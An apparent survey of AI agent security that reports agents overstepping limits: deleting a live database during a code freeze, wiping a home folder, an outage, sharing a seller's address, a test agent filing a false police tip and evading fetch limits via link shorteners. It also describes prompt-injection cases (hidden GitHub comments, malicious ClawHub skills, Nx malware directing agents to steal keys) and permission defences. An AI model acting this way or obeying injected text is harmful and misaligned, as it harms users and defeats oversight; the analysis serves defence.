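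Estimates of how many installations an attacker could take over vary even more. SecurityScorecard rated 63% of the installations it observed as vulnerable but linked only 1,493 of its 40,214 to known vulnerabilities, so the two figures presumably use different definitions. About 15,000 of the 500,000 installations in *ASTELD* were directly exploitable through known flaws.

Attackers look for these machines. Cruz quotes the operators of a honeypot (a decoy server that records attacks), who saw the first probes within minutes. The more sophisticated attackers ignored the language model and tried to bypass the gateway's authentication. A honeypot described by the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded much less activity, with 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI products between March 10 and April 13.

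Weak access control is also the most commonly reported problem. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted reported OpenClaw security failures by type of weakness. Access problems, which include poor authentication, permissive defaults and agents exceeding their permissions, made up 35.3%. Exposure made up 18.4% and injection 16.7%. One user complained that after they connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, it sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The ranking probably understates injection, because a successful injection may leave nothing for the owner to notice, while anyone can find an open gateway with a scan.

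### Malicious skills on ClawHub

An owner with a closed gateway can still let an attacker in by installing a malicious skill. Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January and disclosed a coordinated campaign on February 1. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that another security team, Antiy CERT, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to the campaign by February 5. The skills imitated the names of popular ones and installed programs that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

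Twelve accounts published all 1,184, and one account published 677 of them. The total is therefore a better measure of how often a few accounts published than of the number of attackers. Publishing took almost no effort, since ClawHub required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

Counts of malicious skills also don't measure how many people installed one. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of downloads, so an average skill outside that group reaches far fewer people. But download figures are poor evidence of actual installs, because the attackers had inflated theirs to rank above legitimate skills.

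*SoK* (2026) reports that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, analysed more than 3,016 skills and found hundreds with malicious characteristics. Later surveys cover many more skills but don't establish how many are malicious. Xiong and Zhang compared three security scanners on the 61,990 skills that all three had checked, and their results conflicted on 23,702 of them (38%). Counts of malicious skills could therefore differ greatly between scanners.

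Skills are probably hard to scan partly because most contain no code. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found code files in only about 10% of the 67,453 skills in a snapshot from May 31. The snapshot includes skills that people had confirmed as malicious, but the labels identifying them have been withheld, so outsiders can't yet use them to check which scanner is right.

Owners have little information to help them tell malicious skills from ordinary ones. Xiong and Zhang found signs of privileged actions, such as shell commands or access to credentials, in 85% of the skills they could read, so a request for broad access is weak evidence that a skill is malicious. About 78% of skills had no stars and no comments.

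### Injections on public web pages

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month but leaves out most social media. Google first looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to assess whether the text was out of place on the page, and people checked the results.

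The malicious injections tried to steal data or delete files on a user's machine, but many others were not attacks on the reader. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and others told it what to include in a summary. Businesses tried to get AI assistants to recommend them. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading.

Google didn't say how many injections it found, or how many looked capable of working. It described a small number of attempts at data theft, all fairly crude, and thought its example of a file-deleting instruction was unlikely to succeed. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this is hard to interpret without a starting figure, because it could mean a handful more injections or thousands more.

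In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. Adding two more sources gave them 15,387 injections. More than half of these were meant to make an AI system produce garbage, 157 contained destructive commands, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions.

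They then tested 100 injections on 13 models, with each page in four formats. The models had to summarise the page, and they followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The test did not measure whether a complete agent would have carried out a harmful action.

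Both searches looked for known phrases, so they were more likely to find crude attacks. Wei and colleagues' most carefully written emails read like ordinary requests from coworkers, and a search for "ignore previous instructions" would miss text like that. The low success rate therefore applies to injections that are easy to recognise.

### Hidden instructions on GitHub

On GitHub, where developers store code and discuss changes, a writer can put text in a comment tag that the website doesn't display but an agent still receives. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched for this hidden text directly, without relying on particular phrases. Among 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, they confirmed that 2,281 contained hidden text meant for AI. Only 43 of these were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million of all the items searched.

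The attacks were rare but targeted. Twenty-four addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the project's setup. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets. One attack, hidden in an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, instructed the project's duplicate-detection agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

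Another hidden attack used only plain English. The owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that users asked for. One user requested a new command that would also give that user a million points, and asked the agent to keep the award secret during review. Rejecting every request from outsiders would have defeated the agent's purpose.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked once the researchers removed the hidden comments. The number of attacks did not clearly increase between June and September. Most of the attackers whose accounts still existed had used them for years, so a minimum account age like ClawHub's would have stopped few of them.

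Their review also shows how unreliable automated counts can be. After the researchers excluded text copied from project templates, 1,019 items that a model had labeled "attack" remained, but people confirmed only 32 of them. The verdicts of ClawHub's scanners warrant similar caution.

Two-thirds of the hidden text came from projects coordinating their own agents. For example, an agent might leave a hidden note claiming a task so that others skip it. The rate of such notes in new bug reports and proposed changes grew fivefold in four months. Insiders wrote 94% of them, but anyone who can comment can type the same words. Forty-seven of the notes recorded an approval or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a project's real notes, but they didn't examine whether the software that reads the notes checks who posted them.

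## Incidents in which agents acted on too much permission or the wrong person's word

An agent can do serious harm without an attacker. Between July 2025 and September 2026, agents deleted a live database, wiped a user's home folder, gave out a home address and sent the police a false tip, all while working on tasks that someone had legitimately given them. Another agent was involved in an outage at Amazon, though Amazon disputes that AI caused it. Attackers also got Meta's support assistant to hand over Instagram accounts and, in a separate incident, used coding agents to search developers' machines for keys.

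Amazon, Anthropic, the Philadelphia police and the man whose address leaked all spoke publicly about their own cases. The evidence for the two deletions and the attack on developers is thinner, with only a few second-hand sentences on each in an article by @IT, a Japanese technology site. The article draws on a series by Docker about serious incidents with coding agents between October 2024 and February 2026. Docker makes software that isolates programs from each other, so it has a commercial interest in cases that isolation would have prevented.

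### Two deletions during ordinary work

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from Replit, a service for writing and running software online. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software, the agent wiped the product's live database, destroying more than 1,200 records. According to @IT, Lemkin had told the agent 11 times in plain language not to make changes, but it concluded that recreating the database tables was the cleanest fix.

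Lemkin was the agent's legitimate user, and no outsider's text seems to have played a part, so neither authentication nor a defence against prompt injection would have helped. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation and didn't change the agent's access to the database. A read-only login to the live database would have blocked the deletion. An approval prompt might also have worked here, because Lemkin had asked for the same thing 11 times and would probably have read the prompt.

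In December 2025, a Claude Code user asked the agent to tidy the packages in an old code repository. The agent ran a command that deleted the user's home directory, including the keychain where the Mac stored passwords, and the user could not recover the data. The agent had the same file access as the user, far more than it needed to clean up one repository.

Claude Code at that time asked for approval before running shell commands, unless the user had changed the settings. So either the user approved this command, or an allow rule or bypass mode let it through. @IT doesn't report which. If the user approved it, the prompt failed as the experiments on human approval would predict, because one wrong path in a long command is easy to miss. A sandbox limited to the repository would have protected the home directory in either case. Auto mode's separate check on dangerous deletions now covers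 this case too.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. They wanted to fix a minor bug, according to @IT. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that service was interrupted for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

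Amazon rejected the newspaper's account in a public statement and attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work.

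Amazon and the Financial Times's sources both described an agent that inherited more access than its task needed. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

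Amazon has a good argument about the permission, because a person with the same role could also have deleted the environment. It is less convincing about the agent's choice to use that permission, because an engineer fixing a minor bug would probably not have started by rebuilding everything, and would have had time to reconsider between commands.

AWS says that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", so someone must have approved the deletion or configured Kiro not to ask. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the latter. The employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

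Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Under either account, a second person would have had the chance to stop the deletion, so the dispute matters more for blame than for prevention. The number of incidents is also uncertain. Several employees told the newspaper about another outage involving the agent Amazon Q Developer. According to The Decoder, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", though it had earlier said only that the event did not affect a service customers use.

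### A home address for a stranger

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. He meant it as an experiment, according to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026). Within a day, a buyer he had never heard of came to his home late at night.

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, gives the buyer's side. The buyer, Usman, asked whether the keyboard was available and got an immediate yes. Muse agreed on a price and sent him the address of the seller, Robb. When Usman arrived with his wife and daughter, he wrote that he was there, and Muse answered "yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. Usman gave up after 20 minutes, and an hour later Muse sent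 him an apology in Robb's name for being "tied up".

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but says he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers. The software could plausibly treat a pickup location as something to send to anyone who agrees to buy. Human sellers also share their address eventually, but they choose the buyer and the time, and they know to expect a visitor. Muse needed the address for the sale, but apparently nothing prevented it from also deciding when to disclose it.

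To avoid prompt fatigue, Meta designed Muse to ask before more sensitive actions but let lower-risk ones go ahead if the user had already authorised them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a report on the launch in early September. By Robb's account, Muse didn't ask about the price, the address or the pickup. Either Meta's design counted these as low-risk or already authorised, or the check failed. The design is sensible in principle, but it depends on which actions it treats as sensitive, and most people would consider a home address sensitive.

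TechRadar's *You gotta never do that again* reproduces messages in which Robb told Muse not to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and Muse apologised. Such a rule would have prevented the visit. But Robb gave it as a chat message, so he has to rely on the model to remember and follow it, as Lemkin did with the Replit agent. Meta could enforce the same rule in the harness by holding any message that contains the user's address until the user approves it.

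In this case, it was also the person who was mistaken about identity, rather than the agent. Usman thought he was writing to Robb throughout, but Robb didn't write to him personally until 24 hours later. If Marketplace had labelled the replies as automated, Usman could have asked a person to confirm before setting out. Robb and Usman later made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what went wrong, but Robb can't withdraw an address that a stranger has already seen. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that agents pose a similar problem, because users can revoke an agent's access later but can't take back what it has already read.

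### Test agents on real websites

On July 18, 2026, a Claude model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved killings. It falsely claimed that it might have information about a case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description nearby, and it asked the police to get in touch. The model was taking part in an automated Anthropic test that had it interact with randomly selected websites, according to a police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

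The test instructions told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but they did not explicitly rule out submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenClaw's list of forbidden settings was incomplete in the same way. A false tip to the police is arguably destructive, and Pennsylvania law makes it a misdemeanour for a person to give one knowingly. The model apparently treated the form as another part of a website to test.

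Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such incidents into four categories, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real site, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. An agent can easily evade a limit on which addresses it may request if the tool doesn't also check where a link finally leads.

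*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August 2026, after practice versions of the site failed to load. Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* also mentions the applications but gives no number, so the figure of 20 comes from a little-known news site alone. If Cross is right about the cause, the agents continued their task on the real site when the practice version was unavailable. Had the test environment blocked all other addresses, the test would have failed without any real applications being submitted.

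The police spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. Anthropic found it on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police nine days later. The department called the delay unacceptable but found no evidence of unauthorised access to its systems, which fits Anthropic's description of the incidents as having minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can't judge most of the other cases independently because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

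Anthropic stopped the test that produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access is the stronger safeguard, because an agent that can't reach a police website can't send a tip through it, however the agent interprets its instructions. But without live access, Anthropic learns less about how its models behave on the real web.

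Websites could do some of the checking. Rishi Bhargava, a co-founder of the identity security company Descope, told Tom's Guide that agents now use pages and logins designed for people, often without the site operators' knowledge. He wants agents to identify themselves so that operators can decide what they may do. His company would benefit from such a system, but the tip is a fair example of why one is needed, because it appeared to the police to come from a person who might know something about a killing.

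### Instagram accounts and the wrong email address

Meta let a support chatbot help people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts by linking a new email address to the account and sending that address a one-time code for resetting the password. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on June 1 that instructions for abusing the chatbot had spread on Telegram at the end of May. An attacker claimed to own someone else's account and asked the chatbot to link a new address to it. The chatbot linked the address and sent the attacker the code.

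The attackers could then set a new password and lock out the owner. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the hijacked accounts included the Obama White House's dormant account and those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Someone defaced two of the accounts with pro-Iranian images. The hackers also said they had taken short account names with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars.

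A one-time code proves only that someone can read the mailbox it was sent to. Here the attacker had just supplied that address, so entering the correct code was no evidence of owning the account. Sending the code to the address already on file would have stopped the attack. It would also have locked out genuine owners who had lost access to that mailbox, and account recovery exists partly to help them.

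The hackers said the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. That check doesn't depend on whether the chatbot correctly identifies the person it is talking to. The support assistant was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them, like an email assistant that mistakes a stranger for its owner's accountant.

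Much of the detail comes from a video the hackers published, and Meta had not answered questions about the claims in it when Krebs on Security reported on it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone did confirm an issue and said the company had resolved it. Attacks reportedly continued after that announcement, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, points out that callers have long tricked human support staff in similar ways. But such tricks are easier to repeat at scale on a chatbot. A trick that works on one employee may fail on the next, whereas every attacker in this case was talking to the same system, and the instructions spread in just a weekend.

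### Malicious code that gave agents orders

In a supply-chain attack, attackers put malicious code into Nx, a tool that developers install to manage large code repositories. The code instructed AI agents already on the victims' computers to search for GitHub access tokens and for SSH keys, which let people log in to servers. The attackers then received what the agents found, according to @IT.

This incident is a clearer case of real hostile input than most of the injections researchers have found on public websites, because real keys were stolen. It also differs from the injections in the attack tests because the agent got its task from a program on the developer's machine rather than from the developer. A reviewer that compares each action with the user's request would have had no genuine request to use, unless the harness could tell the program from the developer.

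The malicious code was already running on the machine, so it could presumably have searched for keys without an agent. With an agent, the attackers probably didn't have to write a search that worked on every developer's files, and the activity may have looked like ordinary agent use. A sandbox that kept credentials away from the agent would have blocked the agent's search, but not one by the malicious code itself. Approval prompts would have been less dependable, because a program that can start an agent may also be able to choose its permission settings. Keeping the malicious version of Nx off the machine, or running it where there were no keys to find, would have given more complete protection.

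@IT also cites a report by the security company Kaspersky that an OpenClaw agent read an email with hidden instructions and sent a private key to an outsider. This would be a purer example of indirect prompt injection, but it is unclear from the brief mention whether a criminal or a researcher sent the email, so the incident can't be counted as a confirmed attack.

### The seven cases compared

| Incident | What the agent could do | What started the action | Whose words it acted on | Was identity a problem? |
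|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | change the live database | a request from its user | the user's, except for the freeze | no |
| Kiro | delete a production environment | a task from an engineer | the engineer's | no |
| Claude Code | delete any of the user's files | a request from its user | the user's | no |
| Muse | agree to a sale and share an address | a buyer's message, under the seller's general request | the buyer's | yes, the buyer took the agent for the seller |
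| Anthropic's tests | submit forms on live websites | an automated test | the test's, and the websites' | yes, the police tip appeared to come from a person |
| Meta's support assistant | change an account's email address | a stranger's request | the stranger's | yes, nobody verified the stranger's claim |
| Nx | read credentials and send data out | malicious code | the attacker's | yes, a program took the user's place |

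None of the agents acted on a timer, as OpenClaw does during its heartbeats. Muse came closest to acting proactively, because incoming messages triggered its replies while Robb was away, but he had asked it to handle the sale. The three deletions began with narrow requests from people, which the agents carried out destructively.

Every agent in the table had more access than its task needed, or could use that access without a check. Almost any list of incidents will show this pattern, because an agent without the access to do harm doesn't cause an incident. If an agent misjudges a request inside a good sandbox, the result is an error message that goes unreported. The table is therefore not good evidence that excessive permission causes most agent failures.

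Incidents that cause visible harm are also more likely to become public. Lemkin lost a database, Robb had a stranger at his door, and the Instagram attackers advertised their success. The police tip is the exception, because the police had filed it as spam and the public learned of it only after Anthropic checked its own tests. Companies that don't look for such incidents, or don't publish what they find, will appear safer than Anthropic.

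The known cases aren't enough to calculate a failure rate either. According to Bot Mutiny, Muse had 3 million downloads when the Guardian reported on Robb's keyboard, but nobody has published how many sales Muse arranged without trouble or how many other addresses it shared. Amazon defended Kiro by saying it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may well be true, but to test it, outsiders would need to know how often engineers and agents with the same permissions each work on production systems without breaking them.

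## Permission designs that do not rely on the model's judgement

A read-only login would have protected Jason Lemkin's database whatever commands Replit's agent issued. Such a limit is harder to set for an email assistant, because the right limit changes with each request. Michael and Roesner, who tested the five commercial agents, also reviewed 21 research systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set an agent's permissions.

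### How 21 systems turn a user's wishes into limits

Each system needs a way for the user to state a policy, a way to turn that policy into rules, and a way to enforce the rules. The table counts the ways of stating a policy, so AC4A, which offers two, appears twice.

| How the user states the policy | Systems |
|---|---|
| In ordinary language | 6 |
| By choosing from fixed options, such as "always", "once" or "never" | 5 |
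| Not at all, because a model predicts it from the request or context | 5 |
| With security labels on data | 3 |
| With structured rules | 2 |
| With program code | 1 |

Nine systems can use the policy exactly as the user gave it. Ten use a model to predict the policy or translate it into rules. This saves effort, but the software may then enforce a rule the user did not intend.

Twelve systems enforce their rules deterministically, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. Most of the others use a model to judge each action or to write the code that checks it, and hostile text can mislead that model too.

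Michael and Roesner looked for systems that combine low user effort, formally grounded rules and deterministic enforcement. They conclude that none fully achieves all three, and that AC4A and PRUDENTIA come closest. However, they also list FORGE under all three properties without explaining where it falls short. They found that eleven systems ground their rules in some formalism, but none has a proof that its enforcement code works correctly.

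Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Commercial agents are generally better at this, despite the trouble with revoking access in Cowork.

Four approaches illustrate these choices in practice. Suppose an owner asks her assistant to summarise this week's emails about a building project and send the summary to her manager. One email, from outside the company, contains a hidden instruction to forward a signed contract from her mailbox to a stranger. The assistant needs to read and send email to do the task, so removing either tool would prevent both the task and the attack.

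### Progent limits each tool call

Progent keeps a list of rules outside the agent's model. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the details of the call. For the summary, the rules might allow the assistant to search for project emails and to send mail only to the manager's address. Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

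Even if the hidden text completely fools the assistant, the assistant can't forward the contract, because no rule allows it to email the stranger. Progent returns an error that explains the refusal, and the assistant can still finish the summary.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. Partway through a task, the agent may need tools that the request never mentioned, for example if a colleague's email contains a to-do list. The model then proposes new rules, but by this point it has read text that an attacker may have written.

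Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that can settle certain logical questions exactly. It applies a change automatically only if the new rules allow no call that the old ones blocked. Any other change needs approval. An attacker who misleads the rule-writing model might make the rules too strict for the job, but can't loosen them without approval.

In a May 2026 version of the paper, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues say the agent remained about as useful as before. Both the agent and the rule-writing model ran on GPT-4o, which is now well behind the leading models.

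These headline figures provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee. The tests imitated a careless user by approving every request to loosen the rules, so the solver never stopped a loosened rule from taking effect. The rates were low because of the rules a model wrote, and because that model usually didn't add what the attacker wanted. A separate test, which used only the initial rules the model wrote before seeing any hostile text, is better evidence for fixed limits. In that test, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time.

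Only 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so prompt fatigue should be a smaller problem than with ordinary approval prompts. But an attacker may be behind any of those requests. If the owner's lawyer emails to ask for the contract, Progent has to get the owner's approval or block the request, just as it would for a stranger. Progent also doesn't stop attacks that stay within the rules, such as hidden text that makes the assistant favour one supplier in its summary.

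### AC4A puts permissions on resources

An agent whose email tool is blocked from opening a contract can still reach it through another tool, such as a file tool or a browser. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource rather than to the tool, so one permission applies however the agent tries to reach that resource.

Applications arrange their resources in trees, such as a calendar divided into years, months and days. A permission pairs part of the tree with an action such as read, write or create. When the agent makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call needs, and AC4A subtracts those the user has granted. The call runs only if nothing remains. An agent with permission only to read the calendar for June 2026 can't read July, because the user hasn't granted permission for that month. It can't add an event in June either, because it lacks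 permission to create one.

If the mail application defined folders and recipients as resources, the owner could let the assistant read only the project folder and write only to her manager. The assistant then couldn't open a contract stored elsewhere or write to the stranger. If the contract were in the project folder, only the limit on recipients would protect it. The same permissions would also stop the assistant from opening an older email in another folder that it needed to understand this week's discussion.

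For browser agents, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent has no permission to see. Someone has to write a file that links page elements to resources, and any element missing from the file stays visible, whereas Progent blocks a tool that was left out. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working file for Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. They consider the need to write and maintain these files the system's biggest practical limitation.

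Permissions also last until the user removes them. If a user lets the agent change one event on a certain day, the agent may later delete another event on that day. AC4A has an optional mode in which a model grants any permissions the agent lacks, but Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a log.

The AC4A paper demonstrates its system on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking, using GPT-5.4-mini and deliberately triggering requests that the system should block. The demonstrations show that the checks work as designed, but they don't measure resistance to attacks or the share of ordinary tasks that an agent could still complete.

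### CaMeL plans before anyone reads the email

With Progent and AC4A, the main model reads the hostile email, and the software then limits what the model can do. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps the email away from the model that makes the decisions. It builds on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023.

A privileged model reads the owner's request and writes a plan to fetch the project emails, have them summarised and send the summary to the manager. A quarantined model, which can't call any tools, then reads the emails and writes the summary. The software stores the summary in a variable, which the plan can pass to the email tool without the privileged model seeing its contents. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and who may access it, and checks a policy before every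 tool call.

The hidden request to forward the contract reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything, and the plan has no forwarding step. The attacker may still corrupt the summary, so the manager could receive false information about the project.

This protection rules out some useful work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. But a request like "send my lawyer whatever she asks for today" can't be planned without reading the lawyer's email. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL by default rejects any call whose details derive from untrusted data. Taken literally, this rule would block even the summary for the manager unless the policy made an exception.

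Tallam and Miller report a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo, but the figure is second-hand and their reference for it lists an unrelated paper. Kolluri and colleagues say that deterministic defences have lowered completion rates on the benchmark by up to 30%.

Information can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. Tallam and Miller describe a plan that takes a secret number and fetches a web page that many times. Each request is harmless, but anyone who can read the website's log can count the requests and learn the number. They suggest limiting such loops or asking the user before running them.

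### FIDES attaches labels to data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that also hides untrusted data in variables. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planning model open a variable, but doing so restricts what the agent may do next. The restrictions depend on two labels that FIDES tracks for every piece of data.

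An **integrity label** marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), depending on whether an attacker could have tampered with it. A **confidentiality label** lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label:

- Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, written T ⊔ U = U.
- Only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If A, B and C may read one email, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both: {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

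The conversation also has labels, which combine the labels of everything the planning model has read. Before each tool call, the software checks that the current labels are no more restrictive than the tool's policy allows. Formally, a call with label ℓ and arguments labelled ℓ₁ to ℓₙ may run only if ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument, where ⊑ means "no more restrictive than", π is the policy's limit for the tool, and πᵢ is its limit for argument i.

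In practice, two policies cover most cases. The trusted-action policy allows a call only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. The permitted-flow policy lets the agent send data only to people allowed to read it. Kolluri and colleagues require the trusted-action policy for actions with consequences, such as a bank transfer, but accept either policy for tools that send data out.

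In the contract example, the assistant can leave the emails in variables, have a quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary to the manager. The conversation remains trusted. If the planning model opens the emails instead, the conversation becomes untrusted. An attempt to forward the contract then fails the trusted-action policy, and it also fails the permitted-flow policy because the stranger isn't among the contract's readers. The summary can still go to the manager if she is allowed to read all the emails it is based on.

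The same labels would stop the assistant from paying a genuine bill after reading the payment details in an email. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks failed this way because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

FIDES offers a partial way around this. The planning model can ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker could make the answer wrong but couldn't fit an instruction into it, so a policy may let the agent act on it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests.

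### What the labels cost and what they stopped

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. With the checks, no attack succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The next table gives the share of tasks that the agents completed when not under attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
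|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES regained much of the task completion lost to the checks in three of the four areas, but it still completed far fewer tasks than an agent without protection. It did better with a more capable model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1.

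The count of zero successful attacks leaves out three that AgentDojo's own scoring recorded against FIDES. The researchers dismissed these after inspection. Some of the successes they dismissed across the tests were calls that the software had blocked, but others were messages that the policy allowed or attacks that only altered text.

The researchers also marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An owner doesn't know in advance where an attack will appear, so the result shows only that the checks work when the labels are right. That is still valuable, because an attacker can't get past a correct label by rewording the attack.

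PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES in 2026, makes the labels and policies visible to the planning model so that the model can avoid steps that would need approval. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why this is necessary. It can also prompt the user to endorse an email, which changes the email's label to trusted. For a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

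The newer AgentDojo tests of FIDES include GPT-5, so they are more current than the 2025 results. The ordinary agent in this comparison asked for approval before every action with consequences.

| Agent, using GPT-5 | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
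| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA worked much better with a strong model than with a weak one. With GPT-4o, it completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, while FIDES completed 50.3%. It also cost about 4 to 6 cents per task with GPT-4o, roughly twice as much as FIDES.

On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and website. None succeeded against PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. But the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to open untrusted text to decide what to do. The contract example is harder if the owner wants the assistant to act on what the emails say.

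Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will stop a malicious action when the software asks them about it, but most of the testers in Anthropic's study did not. Endorsement could make such a mistake more harmful. If the owner endorses the email with the hidden text, the conversation remains trusted, which is enough to satisfy the policy for sending data. The contract could then go to the stranger even though he isn't one of its permitted readers.

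Labels also don't protect the user from harmful content in the agent's replies. In one test run, PRUDENTIA took a password-reset link from an untrusted email and showed it to the user without asking for approval. The link was genuine, but the label checks would also have let a fake one through, because the design treats replies to the user as harmless.

### Sandboxes and the services they permit

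All four designs work best when a tool has separate fields for details such as the recipient and the attachment. A shell command is a single field of text that can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a precise rule or label for it. For coding agents, a sandbox is often more practical because the operating system limits what a command can reach, however the agent writes it.

A sandbox is much less useful when an attacker can do harm through a service the agent needs. Tallam and Miller give email as an example, since an agent allowed to send mail can also send out private data. Suppose the owner's assistant runs in a container that can connect only to the company's mail server, which it needs to do its job. The hidden text can't make the assistant upload the contract to a stranger's website, but it could still make the assistant email the contract to any address.

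A list of approved websites has the same weakness if outsiders can also use those sites. An agent with access to a code-hosting service, for example, might copy a secret into a public project there. Preventing this requires restricting the account and the action as well as the address.

Isolation also has to cover the component under attack. Nvidia's sandboxed NemoClaw, for example, did not stop the malicious plugins that Niu and colleagues tested.

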